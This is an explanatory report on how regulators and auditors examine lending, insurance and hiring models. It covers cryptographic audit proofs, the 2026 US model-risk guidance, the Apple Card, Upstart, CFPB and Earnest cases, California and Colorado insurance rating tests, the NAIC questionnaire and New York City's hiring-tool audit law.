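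The firm does not know in advance which decisions the auditor will pick, so it would have to use the committed model for nearly everyone. If it falsifies records or switches models in a way that changes the measured gap by ε, and the auditor samples ν decisions per group, the chance of catching it is at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν.

With 1,000 decisions per group, a firm that hides one percentage point of the gap has at most a 0.7% chance of escaping detection. With 3,800 per group, the number Franzese and colleagues used, the chance is about 5 in a billion. At that sample size, the third stage took about 83 minutes on a laptop. The sample does not have to grow with the number of applicants, so the method suits large lenders.

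A US lender could not use OATH as published. The first stage sets a separate cutoff for each group, which is disparate treatment if the groups are racial. Every stage also needs each applicant's group, which most lenders do not have. The lender could use a single cutoff and a race proxy, but it would then prove a gap between estimated groups. Overridden decisions would fail the third stage because they would not match the model's, so the lender would have to log them separately. Franzese and colleagues tested OATH on logistic regression and neural networks. It should also work for tree ensembles if there is a way to prove their output, but the published results do not show how long that would take.

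#### How the firm trained the model

With *ZKBoost*, a firm commits to its training data and its trees, then proves that XGBoost's training procedure produces those trees from those data. For 100 trees and about 30,000 credit card customers, the proof took 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 on a slower connection. The firm and the verifier exchanged 61 gigabytes. The program uses simplified arithmetic to avoid rounding differences between computers, and this changed accuracy by no more than 1%.

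The protocol does not cover XGBoost's usual treatment of missing values, so it cannot certify the default branches used when a field is blank. It also checks that every split is the one with the largest gain. A model trained under a monotonicity constraint would fail this check wherever the constraint had ruled out the largest-gain split, so a lender would need an extended version of the protocol.

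A training proof does not show that the model is fair or monotone. ZKAudit, a system for neural networks, adds a second stage, where an outsider can ask the firm to calculate anything from the hidden data and model and prove that the answer is correct. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) reports that each proof takes about 10 milliseconds to check. Producing the proofs for an audit cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

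*FairZK* (2025) measures fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, without using the training data. Proving the result for a model with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds. Because the measure uses only summary information about the inputs, it cannot show the actual gap between groups of a lender's applicants.

#### What the proofs leave out

None of these methods shows that the data are genuine. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that ZKAudit does not protect against manipulated training data. OATH assumes that applicants tell the truth, that nobody creates fake applicants, and that the firm does not collude with the auditor or the applicants. In the payroll example, the lender could prove that every decision, including the 400 wrong approvals, came from the committed model.

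Trusted hardware requires less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, but the auditor has to trust the hardware. The firm runs the test in a sealed part of a processor, which issues a signed statement of which model ran and under what conditions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) favours this approach for large language models, for which zero-knowledge proofs still take too much computation. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties trust only the cryptography, and sampling for systems that make many decisions quickly.

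A regulator that can demand the model file has little need for zero-knowledge proofs, because fingerprints and a replay are simpler and also work for trees with missing values and constraints. The proofs are more useful to applicants, researchers and business customers, to whom a lender would not show its model.

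## Examining a lender's model

A regulator can demand a lender's model file, decision logs and internal messages, so an examination could use every method described so far. US examiners have mostly used two simpler methods, reading the lender's records and comparing outcomes between groups.

### What examiners ask a bank for

For fifteen years, bank examiners worked from the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. Neither document sets an order of examination, but each of these items depends on the earlier ones, so it makes sense to ask for them in this order:

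1. The inventory lists the models in use or under development. A model missing from it is likely to escape every later check.
2. The documentation explains each model's purpose, data, inputs and known limits, and why the developers preferred it to the alternatives.
3. The validation report comes from people independent of the developers. They test the model with extreme inputs and with several inputs changed at once.
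4. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what borrowers actually did.
5. Monitoring reports show whether the data feeds are still accurate and whether the model still suits the bank's current customers and products.
6. For a bought-in model, the bank has to show that it did all this even if the vendor withheld the code.

Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 new borrowers a 3% chance of default. The bank should expect about 300 defaults, and with random variation the number would usually fall between 267 and 333. If 360 borrowers default, the bank has to find out why. The cause may be a recession rather than the model, because a recession makes many borrowers default at once, while the calculation of that range assumes they default independently.

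These checks mainly protect the bank. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so a model could pass all six checks and still break the age rule in Regulation B. The third check comes closest to testing such rules, because a validator who raises an applicant's income and sees the score fall has found a violation. But trying selected values doesn't prove that the model always obeys the rule. Examiners look for discrimination in separate fair lending examinations.

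### What changed in April 2026

The new guidance is 12 pages long, compared with 21 for the old one, and much of what the agencies cut was specific.

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Banks should make their policies consistent with it | Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism" |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
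| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Validators | No stake in the result, and explicit authority to challenge developers | Sufficiently independent, but the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Changes to code | Only by approved people, with every change logged | No specific advice |
| Overrides | Record the reasons and track how the overridden cases turn out | No specific advice |
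| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving" |

A footnote in the new guidance preserves the agencies' power to act when poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third agency involved, made a more cautious promise. Its *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism, so the agency can still raise it alongside another problem.

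The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also rescinds the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. An appendix to that guidance covered cases where a lender could replace an input with a comparably predictive one that had a less discriminatory result. SR 26-2 has no section on credit scoring.

The argument for the change is that examiners had been treating advice as rules. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, reports industry complaints that examiners applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. Banks spent heavily on fixed validation cycles and documentation. A small bank with a few simple models gains little from a full annual review of each, and the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that it did not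 require annual reviews.

That argument is much weaker for a large bank's credit scoring model. Code controls and override analysis cost little compared with building such a model, and they catch faults that a test of the model alone would miss, such as an unrecorded change to a cutoff. The new guidance doesn't stop a bank from keeping these controls or an examiner from asking about them. But an examiner who finds them missing now has to connect the gap to a legal violation or an unsafe practice before criticising the bank, and applicants may already have been harmed by then. Excluding generative AI from the guidance also makes examination harder, because the agencies tell banks to rely on their general risk management for it, which gives an examiner little to measure them against.

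### New York's Apple Card inquiry

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019, and Goldman's New York bank made the credit decisions. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar differences, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation.

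For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and ran a regression on nearly 400,000 New York applications made between the card's launch and the first complaints. It concluded that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. But it criticised the issuing bank's customer service, because customers had to wait six months to appeal their credit terms and staff could not explain those terms.

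The spouses' complaints had a fairly ordinary explanation. Couples who shared their finances still had separate credit histories. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards while the other had only one.

The regression compares men and women who are otherwise similar, not their overall approval rates. Suppose a bank approves 80% of applicants with a long credit history and 40% of those with a short one, regardless of sex. If 70% of men and 50% of women have a long history, the bank approves 68% of men and 60% of women. A regression that controls for credit history finds no difference between the sexes, yet the impact ratio is 0.88. The method can show that the bank treated similar applicants alike, but not whether another model would have served the bank as well with a smaller gap. The department warned that lawful credit scores can perpetuate past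 discrimination.

The department did not publish the regression's control variables or coefficients, or explain how it identified applicants' sex, so outsiders cannot check the result. The size of the dataset makes it unlikely that chance hid a large gap between similar applicants.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs a lending platform whose model predicts default and early repayment for several banks and investors. The model's inputs include applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended colleges serving mainly minority students. Upstart disputed this, then reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, test the model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

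Before the tests began, Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by average admission test scores and started grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. If graduates of those colleges earned 40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earned 50,000, the model would treat a college in the first group at 44,000 like one in the second at 55,000, because each is 10% above its group's average. Under the 2026 version of Regulation B, an opponent could call this adjustment an intentional use of race.

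#### Proxies and approval gaps

Relman Colfax first looked for close proxies, meaning inputs that help the model only or mainly because they correlate with a protected trait. It found no evidence of any. Some inputs predicted well whether a borrower was 62 or older, but they also carried other information about repayment. Upstart limits the risk of an age proxy by capping inputs that measure time. With a cap of 20 years, for example, a credit history of 40 years would count as 20. The test examined inputs one at a time, so it could not rule out that the model combines several inputs into a proxy.

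The approval test compared groups without adjusting for creditworthiness, unlike the Apple Card regression. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) treats a statistically significant gap as large enough to investigate if the impact ratio is below 0.90. Only Black applicants had a ratio below that level. The firm had to estimate applicants' race. It stressed that such a gap is common in credit models and does not by itself show a violation, but its method then requires the lender to look for a less discriminatory model.

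#### When an alternative is good enough

The firm found a model with a smaller gap for Black applicants and considered it a likely viable alternative. Upstart had replaced its own model before the firm finished its analysis, so the firm recommended a procedure for future versions rather than recommending the alternative it had found. Upstart accepted most of the procedure but rejected the test for whether an alternative performs well enough.

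Both sides measured performance by dividing past loans into parts, training a model on all but one and calculating its error on the part left out. They then repeated this for each part. The disagreement was about what to do with the results, as these invented figures show:

| Error on part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 500 | 520 | 480 | 510 | 490 | 500 |
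| Alternative | 505 | 527 | 486 | 518 | 494 | 506 |

Relman Colfax asked how far the current model's average error might move on similar data. The standard error of that average is about 7 points here, so an alternative with an average error of 506 falls within the range and counts as viable. Upstart compared the two models on each part of the data. The alternative is worse on every part, by 4 to 8 points, and the standard error of the average difference is only 0.7, so by this test the alternative is clearly worse.

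Upstart's calculation shows that a difference exists, and the firm's was meant to show whether it matters. But the firm's range depends on how the error is measured as well as on the business, and a lender's tolerance for lost accuracy shouldn't shrink because it ran more tests. For Upstart's actual model, the range was 10 points with five parts and would have been about 5 with fifteen, although the firm thought the second figure too narrow.

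Upstart's own practice offers a better starting point. It usually adopted a new model only if the average error improved by at least 1 point, because smaller gains did not justify switching. Upstart would therefore find it hard to reject a fairer model for raising the average error by less than 1 point. For larger increases, the parties needed to estimate the financial effect. The firm tried to do this and found direct gains for Upstart but possible harm to the lenders and investors it depends on.

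The firm also tested whether a loss of accuracy measured during development would persist on later loans. It trained one XGBoost model and a less discriminatory alternative on about four years of loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five parts of the later data. This suggests that small differences in accuracy during development may not predict differences in use. However, this was a single experiment with three months of later loans and a simplified version of Upstart's model. The firm had also used data up to 2021 to choose which inputs to drop, so the later loans were not a fully independent test of the alternative.

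The parties never agreed. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Relman Colfax concedes that a court might side with Upstart, but warns that if an alternative must match the original exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, since developers choose the original model because it scores best on the chosen measure. Upstart proposed its own search method, based on adversarial debiasing, but planned to use it for approval gaps mainly when the impact ratio fell below 0.80. Relman Colfax did not validate that method, and because the monitorship was voluntary, it could not force Upstart to accept the stricter test.

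### The CFPB's examinations

CFPB examiners had more power, and they searched for alternative models themselves. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of credit card and car lenders. At the card lenders, examiners found worse approval and pricing outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for White ones. They built alternative models with open-source debiasing software, keeping the lenders' learning algorithms and credit strategies. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to narrow the gaps meaningfully while predicting about as well. The examiners told the lenders to run their own searches and record the business need behind each model.

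Some of the car lenders' models used more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had no adequate process for checking inputs for discrimination before adding them. They kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much, even if they had identified it in their own analysis as a strong predictor of a protected trait. A lender can measure an input's effect by retraining the model without it and comparing both accuracy and the gap between groups.

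The car lenders had also never confirmed that their software chose the right reasons to give in refusal letters, so examiners ordered them to test it. One simple test is to change a refused applicant's inputs, one at a time, to the level of a typical approved applicant. This would at least reveal any stated reason that has no effect on the score.

The CFPB named no lenders and published no figures for the gaps, the reductions or the loss of accuracy. It also writes "institutions" in the plural even when a finding concerns only one. The findings show that examiners can build plausible alternatives themselves, but without figures a reader can't tell how much those alternatives would have helped or whether "comparable" performance would have satisfied Upstart.

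The CFPB released the report on the last Friday before the change of administration in January 2025, according to lawyers on Troutman's podcast *The FinReg Frontier*. The agency's removal of the effects test took effect in July 2026, and since then its examiners have had no basis in Regulation B for ordering a search for less discriminatory models. But the report's findings about refusal letters rest on a duty that still applies.

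### The Earnest settlement

The Massachusetts investigation of Earnest relied heavily on comparing the company's written policies with what its staff did. One policy required employees to certify in writing to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the fair lending rules. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that no employee ever did so, a failure that an examiner who read only the policy would have missed.

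The state also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, and that it designed a later model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its refinancing decisions. A model trained this way can reproduce the effects of an old input or an underwriter's habits even after the lender has stopped relying on them. Earnest had also tried to automate the reasons it gave for refusals. When the software failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to supply one without knowing why the model had declined the applicant.

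Under the settlement, Earnest may not use college default rates or school rank in any model. It must test its models and knockout rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff. It must use interpretable models and be able to check every reason in every refusal letter. After its first compliance report, it must send the state three annual reports, and the state can request the underlying data.

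The settlement attributes a racial gap to the college default rate but gives no figures for the gap and doesn't explain how the state measured it. Because the case settled, no court has tested that evidence. The state argued that using the default rate violated ECOA and was also an unfair practice under Massachusetts consumer law. The 2026 rule weakens the ECOA argument for future cases but doesn't affect the consumer law argument.

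### What the examiners checked for themselves

| Examination | Tested or compared directly | Taken from the lender, assumed or unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Card | Outcomes in the bank's application data | The bank's account of why it made each complainant's decision |
| Upstart | Approval gaps in two quarters of 2021, possible proxies, and alternative models | The gaps in early 2022, the current model's average error, and whether the model met a legitimate business need |
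| CFPB | Gaps in approvals and prices, and alternative models | Card lenders' progress with their searches, and car lenders' reports on validating refusal reasons, which were still under review |
| Earnest | Written policies against internal messages and staff practice | How the state measured the effect of the college default rate |

The New York regulator also noted that Goldman had a fair lending programme to keep prohibited traits out of its model, but it did not describe testing whether the model used them. None of the four published accounts mentions a proof that a rule holds for every applicant, or a replay of logged decisions through a saved copy of the model. A replay of the Apple Card applications could have shown whether the bank's stated policy produced its actual decisions. If the model is a tree ensemble, examiners who have the model file could add both the proof and the replay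 with little extra work.

### Examinations since the 2026 changes

*Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) relays a Reuters report of 12 June, based on three unnamed sources, that federal examiners now ask about AI in every bank examination. The OCC and the Federal Reserve ask banks to map their use of AI in lending and other high-risk areas. They also ask which vendors and subcontractors are involved, whether a system can reach data it was never meant to reach, who oversees it and whether the bank can shut it down.

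These questions extend the inventory and vendor checks to systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The answers don't show whether a score obeys any particular rule, since a bank can have fully mapped a model and be able to shut it off even if the model penalises applicants for turning 62. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, which could lead to more specific guidance.

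State officials have more reason to examine outcomes, because several states still prohibit unjustified gaps in them. They also have authority over lenders that are not banks, such as Earnest. Before its settlement with Earnest, Massachusetts had applied its existing consumer protection and discrimination laws to AI in an April 2024 advisory, which the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office cites in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

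California may also step up enforcement of discrimination law in lending and housing. Place (2026), in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*, reported on 3 September that the legislature had passed a bill to allow this, but the bill still needed the governor's approval. A lender should check the governor's decision before treating the bill as law.

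## Reviewing an insurer's model

A lender can use a new model without showing it to anyone outside the firm, but car and home insurers in many US states have to show the regulator their rates, and often the model behind them, before or soon after they start charging them. In a prior-approval state, such as California, the insurer must wait for the regulator's approval. In a file-and-use state, it must file first but doesn't have to wait for approval, and in a use-and-file state, it must file within a set period after launch. Life insurers usually don't need approval for their prices.

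State laws generally prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. "Unfairly discriminatory" has traditionally meant charging different prices to people with the same expected costs. An insurer can therefore charge two racial groups very different average premiums without breaking this rule, as long as the groups' expected claims differ too. Reviewers spend most of their effort checking whether each input predicts claims.

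### What reviewers request

Older pricing models are mostly generalised linear models (GLMs), a type of regression whose results an insurer can print as a table of multipliers. For example, if the base premium is 800 and the multipliers are 1.3 for a recent accident and 0.9 for low mileage, a customer with both pays 936. The regression also gives a margin of error for each multiplier, so a reviewer can check whether the insurer had enough claims data to estimate the 1.3 reliably.

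A tree ensemble has no such table. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state insurance regulators, has a white paper that lists what reviewers should request about a regression model, with an appendix that adapts the list to trees. The usual substitutes for a table of multipliers each leave something out:

| Request | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
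| Training settings | The number and depth of the trees, and any monotonicity constraints | A constraint on the wrong column |
| Importance ranking | Which inputs improve the predictions most | Whether an input raises or lowers the premium |
| Partial dependence plot | The average prediction as one input changes | Customers for whom the effect runs the other way |
| Results on held-back data | Whether the model predicts claims it has not seen | Odd behaviour in rare cases |
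| Premium changes for current customers | Who would pay more, and how much | Customers the insurer does not have yet |

The plot is the closest equivalent to a multiplier, but it is also the easiest to misread, because it shows an average over customers. Suppose that driving 12,000 miles a year instead of 8,000 raises predicted claims by 60 for half of the customers and lowers them by 20 for the other half. The plot shows a rise of 20, which looks sensible. A reviewer who has the model's trees can use a solver to find the customers whose predicted claims fall, but the plot alone doesn't reveal them.

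Some insurers try to avoid the problem by using decision trees only to sort customers into, say, 20 tiers, and then filing a multiplier for each tier. The filed table is easy to read, but it doesn't show how customers are assigned to tiers, so a reviewer still needs the model that assigns them.

### California's ranking of rating factors

California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires car insurers to base premiums on three factors, in decreasing order of importance: driving safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience. Insurers may also use other factors that the insurance commissioner has approved, but these must matter less than the first three.

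To check this, a regulator needs a number for importance. The statute leaves the weights to regulations, and insurers have to follow the method set out there. A simple measure shows the principle. Let m be the average multiplier for a factor across all of the insurer's customers. The factor's weight is the average distance between a customer's multiplier and m, divided by m. For an invented insurer:

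| Factor | Multipliers and share of customers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Driving record | 0.90 for 80%, 1.30 for 15%, 1.70 for 5% | 0.16 |
| Annual mileage | 0.85 for 30%, 1.00 for 40%, 1.15 for 30% | 0.09 |
| Years of experience | 0.95 for 80%, 1.20 for 20% | 0.08 |
| Home area (optional) | 0.90 for 50%, 1.10 for 50% | 0.10 |

For driving record, the average multiplier is 1.00, so the weight is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.16. The three mandatory factors are in the right order, but home area outweighs two of them, so the plan fails. The insurer can fix this by moving the area multipliers closer to 1. At 0.925 and 1.075, the weight is 0.075 and the plan passes. Customers in the cheaper area then pay almost 3% more than before, and those in the more expensive area about 2% less. Their expected claims haven't changed, but the rule deliberately overrides part of what the claims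 data show.

The weights depend on the customers as well as the multipliers. If another insurer used the same table but 96% of its customers had a clean record, 3% were in the middle group and 1% were in the worst, the weight of driving record would drop to about 0.04, well below that of mileage. The ranking is therefore a population property. Most population properties require sampling, but the insurer knows every customer's multipliers, so the regulator can calculate these weights exactly for the current customers.

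The ranking says nothing about direction. An insurer that charged careless drivers less could still give driving record the largest weight, since the measure ignores whether a multiplier is above or below the average. (A separate part of Proposition 103 requires a discount of at least 20% for good drivers.)

A tree ensemble has no single multiplier for mileage to put in the table. The regulator would have to split each premium among the factors by a convention such as Shapley values, which is ambiguous in the same way as ranking the reasons for a refusal. An insurer that wants to show compliance therefore has a good reason to keep its final prices as tables.

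### Colorado's test for life insurers

A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside data about consumers in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and several other traits. The state tried to write a test of outcomes, under which a worse outcome for a group is unfair only if it goes beyond what the underlying insurance risk reasonably justifies. This law is separate from the general AI act that the legislature repealed in 2026.

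The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, from 2023, turned the racial part of this into a calculation for life insurers. It covers outside data such as credit scores, purchasing habits and home ownership, along with any model that uses them. Medical history, driving records, and income as stated on the application count as traditional factors. For approvals, the insurer would do the following each year:

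1. Estimate the race or ethnicity of everyone who has applied since it began using outside data, with the name-and-address proxy BIFSG. The groups are White, Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander.
2. Fit a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of approval, with estimated race as an input. The insurer may control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. Stop unless a group's approval rate differs from that of White applicants with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time.
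4. Stop unless the difference is at least five percentage points.
5. Fit two more regressions with every underwriting variable, one with race and one without, and compare the coefficients of the outside variables. If any of them differs, the insurer must treat that variable, and the model that uses it, as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem.

#### A worked example

Suppose an insurer's only outside variable is a flag for poor credit. Assume the race estimates are correct and the other underwriting variables do not matter.

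| | No flag | Flag | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 752 of 800 approved (94%) | 148 of 200 (74%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Black | 470 of 500 approved (94%) | 370 of 500 (74%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |

The gap is six points and the p-value is below 0.0001, so the insurer has to go on to the last step. Without race, the flag's coefficient is the log-odds of approval with the flag minus the log-odds without it:

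ln(0.74 / 0.26) − ln(0.94 / 0.06) = 1.046 − 2.752 = −1.706.

Adding race leaves it at exactly −1.706, because Black and White applicants with the same flag status have the same approval rate. The flag passes, even though it causes the entire gap.

The last step is fundamentally flawed. The insurer did not use race to make its decisions, so once a regression includes everything the insurer did use, race has nothing left to explain. A near-perfect stand-in for race could therefore pass this step.

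#### Why almost every variable would fail anyway

In practice, noise would probably make the flag fail. If the insurer had refused one more unflagged Black applicant, the flag's coefficient would be −1.692 with race left out of the model and about 0.0045 closer to zero with race included. The draft counts "any difference" and sets no tolerance, but both figures round to −1.69, so the result could depend on how many decimal places the insurer reports. Even if race plays no part in the decisions, chance will typically shift the coefficient by about 0.05 in a sample of this size.

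Another problem with logistic regression is that the flag's coefficient can change when race is added, even if the flag isn't a proxy for race. Suppose that half of each group has the flag, and that approval rates are 90% without it and 75% with it for White applicants, and 75% and 50% for Black applicants. The flag is equally common in both groups, so it isn't a proxy for race, but its coefficient still moves from −1.04 to −1.10 when race is added. This happens because the odds ratios for separate groups don't average out to the odds ratio for everyone together, so more data would not help.

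The regression's coefficients can also shift because it fits the insurer's model poorly. If the insurer decides with a tree ensemble, a regression that gives each variable one fixed effect will describe the decisions only roughly, and the race variable can pick up some of the error.

A tolerance of about 0.1 in this example would stop most failures due to chance, but the draft would then pass the flag that causes the gap. The test would be better if the two regressions predicted deaths instead of approvals. Like the earlier check on engine size, it would then show whether the flag still predicts the risk once race is included. That would also be closer to the statutory question of whether the insurance risk justifies the outcome. But deaths take years to accumulate, and the insurer sees them only among people it insured. Retraining the underwriting model without the flag, as suggested earlier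 for the car lenders' inputs, is quicker.

#### The first two thresholds

Nearly every variable that reaches the last step would fail, so the outcome depends mostly on the two earlier thresholds. An insurer with the same six-point gap but only 100 applicants in each group would stop at the first threshold, because its p-value would be about 0.2. A large insurer that approves 98% of White applicants and 94% of Black applicants would stop at the second, because the gap is only four points, even though it refuses Black applicants three times as often.

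The draft has a similar test for premiums. The insurer predicts the premium per $1,000 of cover, and has to examine its variables if a group's premium differs significantly from that of White customers and is at least 5% above the average for all policies. The second comparison can hide a gap when the group is large. Suppose White customers pay $2.00, Hispanic customers pay $2.12, and each group holds half of the policies, so the average is $2.06. Hispanic customers pay 6% more than White customers but only 3% more than the average, so the insurer doesn't have to examine its variables.

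#### What insurers in Colorado must do now

Colorado had still not adopted a testing rule in June 2026. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* summarises a bulletin that the regulator first issued in October 2024 and reissued on 10 June 2026. Under the bulletin, insurers need not describe any quantitative testing for unfair discrimination in their annual reports until the state adopts testing standards for their line of insurance. A life insurer preparing its report for 1 December therefore had to check whether this waiver still applied.

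The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* extended the state's governance rule from life insurers to private car insurers and health benefit plans on 15 October 2025. An insurer that uses outside data must have board oversight, an inventory of its data sources and models with version control, monitoring for drift, and a complaints process that gives people enough information to act on an adverse decision. The insurer remains responsible for models it buys. An officer signs the annual report to confirm compliance, or the insurer files a plan to correct what is missing.

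The regulation requires insurers to fix unfair discrimination only when it is "detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division", and the Division has not yet established any. The 2021 law still prohibits the discrimination, but there is no agreed way to find it. A poor test may be worse than none, since insurers would spend their effort explaining noise in regression coefficients.

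### The NAIC's questionnaire

The NAIC has taken a different approach and written a common set of questions about insurers' use of AI. The document was originally called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, but the working group in charge renamed it because the title confused people about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. State regulators can use it in their existing examinations or as a separate inquiry. It is not a certification, a rating or a new law.

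Version 5.0, published for comment in September 2026 as NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, has four exhibits:

| Exhibit | What the insurer supplies |
|---|---|
| A: Use of AI | The number of AI systems and models in each area of the business, and an inventory of models with a risk level for each |
| B: Governance | How it oversees, tests and buys AI systems, as a narrative or a checklist |
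| C: High-risk models | Each model's version, purpose, developer, limits, testing and date of last test, and any regulatory action over it |
| D: Data | Which of 25 categories of data a model uses, such as income, driving behaviour or social media, and who supplied them |

Regulators can start with Exhibit A and stop there if an insurer uses little AI. For a pricing model, Exhibits C and D are the most useful. They might show, for example, that a car insurer's model uses education level and was last tested two years ago, and the regulator can then ask about both.

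All four exhibits rely on the insurer's own description, and none requires the model file, a sample of decisions or a test run by the regulator. An insurer sets its own criteria for high risk, so it could rate a pricing model as moderate and leave it out of Exhibit C. The inventory is a partial safeguard, because the regulator can see the rating and ask for an explanation. However, the supplement defines inherent risk as the risk of "economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting" before controls, much as US bank regulators define model risk. A model that overcharges one group of customers might carry little risk under that definition. The insurer must state each model's effect on consumers in a separate column, which a regulator should read first.

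#### The pilot

Twelve states tried out the questions between March and September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. According to the March minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), most states chose one to ten insurers each, and two chose more. Some used the questions in formal examinations and others as a survey, and each state could change them, so the answers are hard to compare across states.

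The pilot mainly improved the wording. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* lists the changes. Staff added definitions, an explicit request for the model inventory, and questions about explainability and vendor models. They also gave GLMs their own columns in Exhibit A, so that a regulator can tell an insurer with 40 regression models from one with 40 neural networks or tree ensembles (which fall under "other"). The published papers do not report any state finding a model that broke a rule.

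At the group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, said that a monitoring dashboard that never leads to a change is weak evidence, according to the minutes published by NAIC. He said a company should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. He also said that insurers mostly tell AM Best about their AI governance in conversation, and that he had seen little of it in writing. An examiner could apply his suggestion by asking for the last three cases in which monitoring led to a change in a model.

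#### Insurers' objections

The American Academy of Actuaries' *Exposure Draft of AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2025) welcomed the exhibits as a structured but flexible starting point. Insurers were more critical, and the fullest set of objections is in the American Council of Life Insurers' *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), a letter sent that December, before the pilot began. The trade group wanted participation to be voluntary, with no penalties for what regulators found. It asked states not to repeat one another's requests, and to accept any answer an insurer had given in the past 12 months. It also wanted stronger confidentiality, a separate tool for financial examinations and the removal of Exhibit D, which it considered too burdensome. BenefitsPRO (2025) reported that Blue Cross insurers asked regulators to narrow their requests and respect confidentiality terms in vendor contracts.

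The complaint about repeated requests is reasonable, since an insurer operating in all twelve pilot states might have had to answer similar questions many times. Version 5.0 says that regulators "may accept" earlier answers that are still current, which is less than the life insurers wanted. Regulators said they would rely on the confidentiality protections that already apply to examinations. They also kept Exhibit D. Mondaq's *What to Do If You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warned insurers that some states could make participation mandatory.

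One of the life insurers' proposals was to exclude from Exhibit A any algorithm that does not make autonomous decisions. This would have badly weakened the exercise, because the count would have omitted pricing and underwriting models that give their scores to a person, even if that person almost always follows the score. Version 5.0 instead counts any model that automates or "augments" a decision about a consumer, including one that only recommends an answer.

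The working group planned two more drafts, with a vote on version 7.0 at the NAIC's national meeting in November 2026. The exhibits are optional for states and each regulator can adapt them, so an insurer preparing for an examination should check whether the vote went ahead and which version its state uses.

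## Auditing a hiring tool

Many states make car insurers file their rates, but no US agency reviews hiring tools before employers use them. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, relies on publication instead. An employer may screen applicants with certain automated tools only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for gaps between demographic groups within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results online.

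### Which tools the law covers

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its official rules apply to tools that give applicants a score, ranking, label or recommendation, but only if a computer at least partly chose the tool's inputs and how much each one counts. This includes tree ensembles but excludes scorecards whose points a manager set by hand.

Coverage also depends on how the employer uses the output. The law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers buy the same tool. One weights the score at 40%, the interview at 30% and experience at 30%, so the law applies. The other weights the score and the interview at 40% each and experience at 20%. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so this employer needs no audit unless it lets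 the score overrule other conclusions. Each employer makes this judgement itself, and outsiders rarely see the weights.

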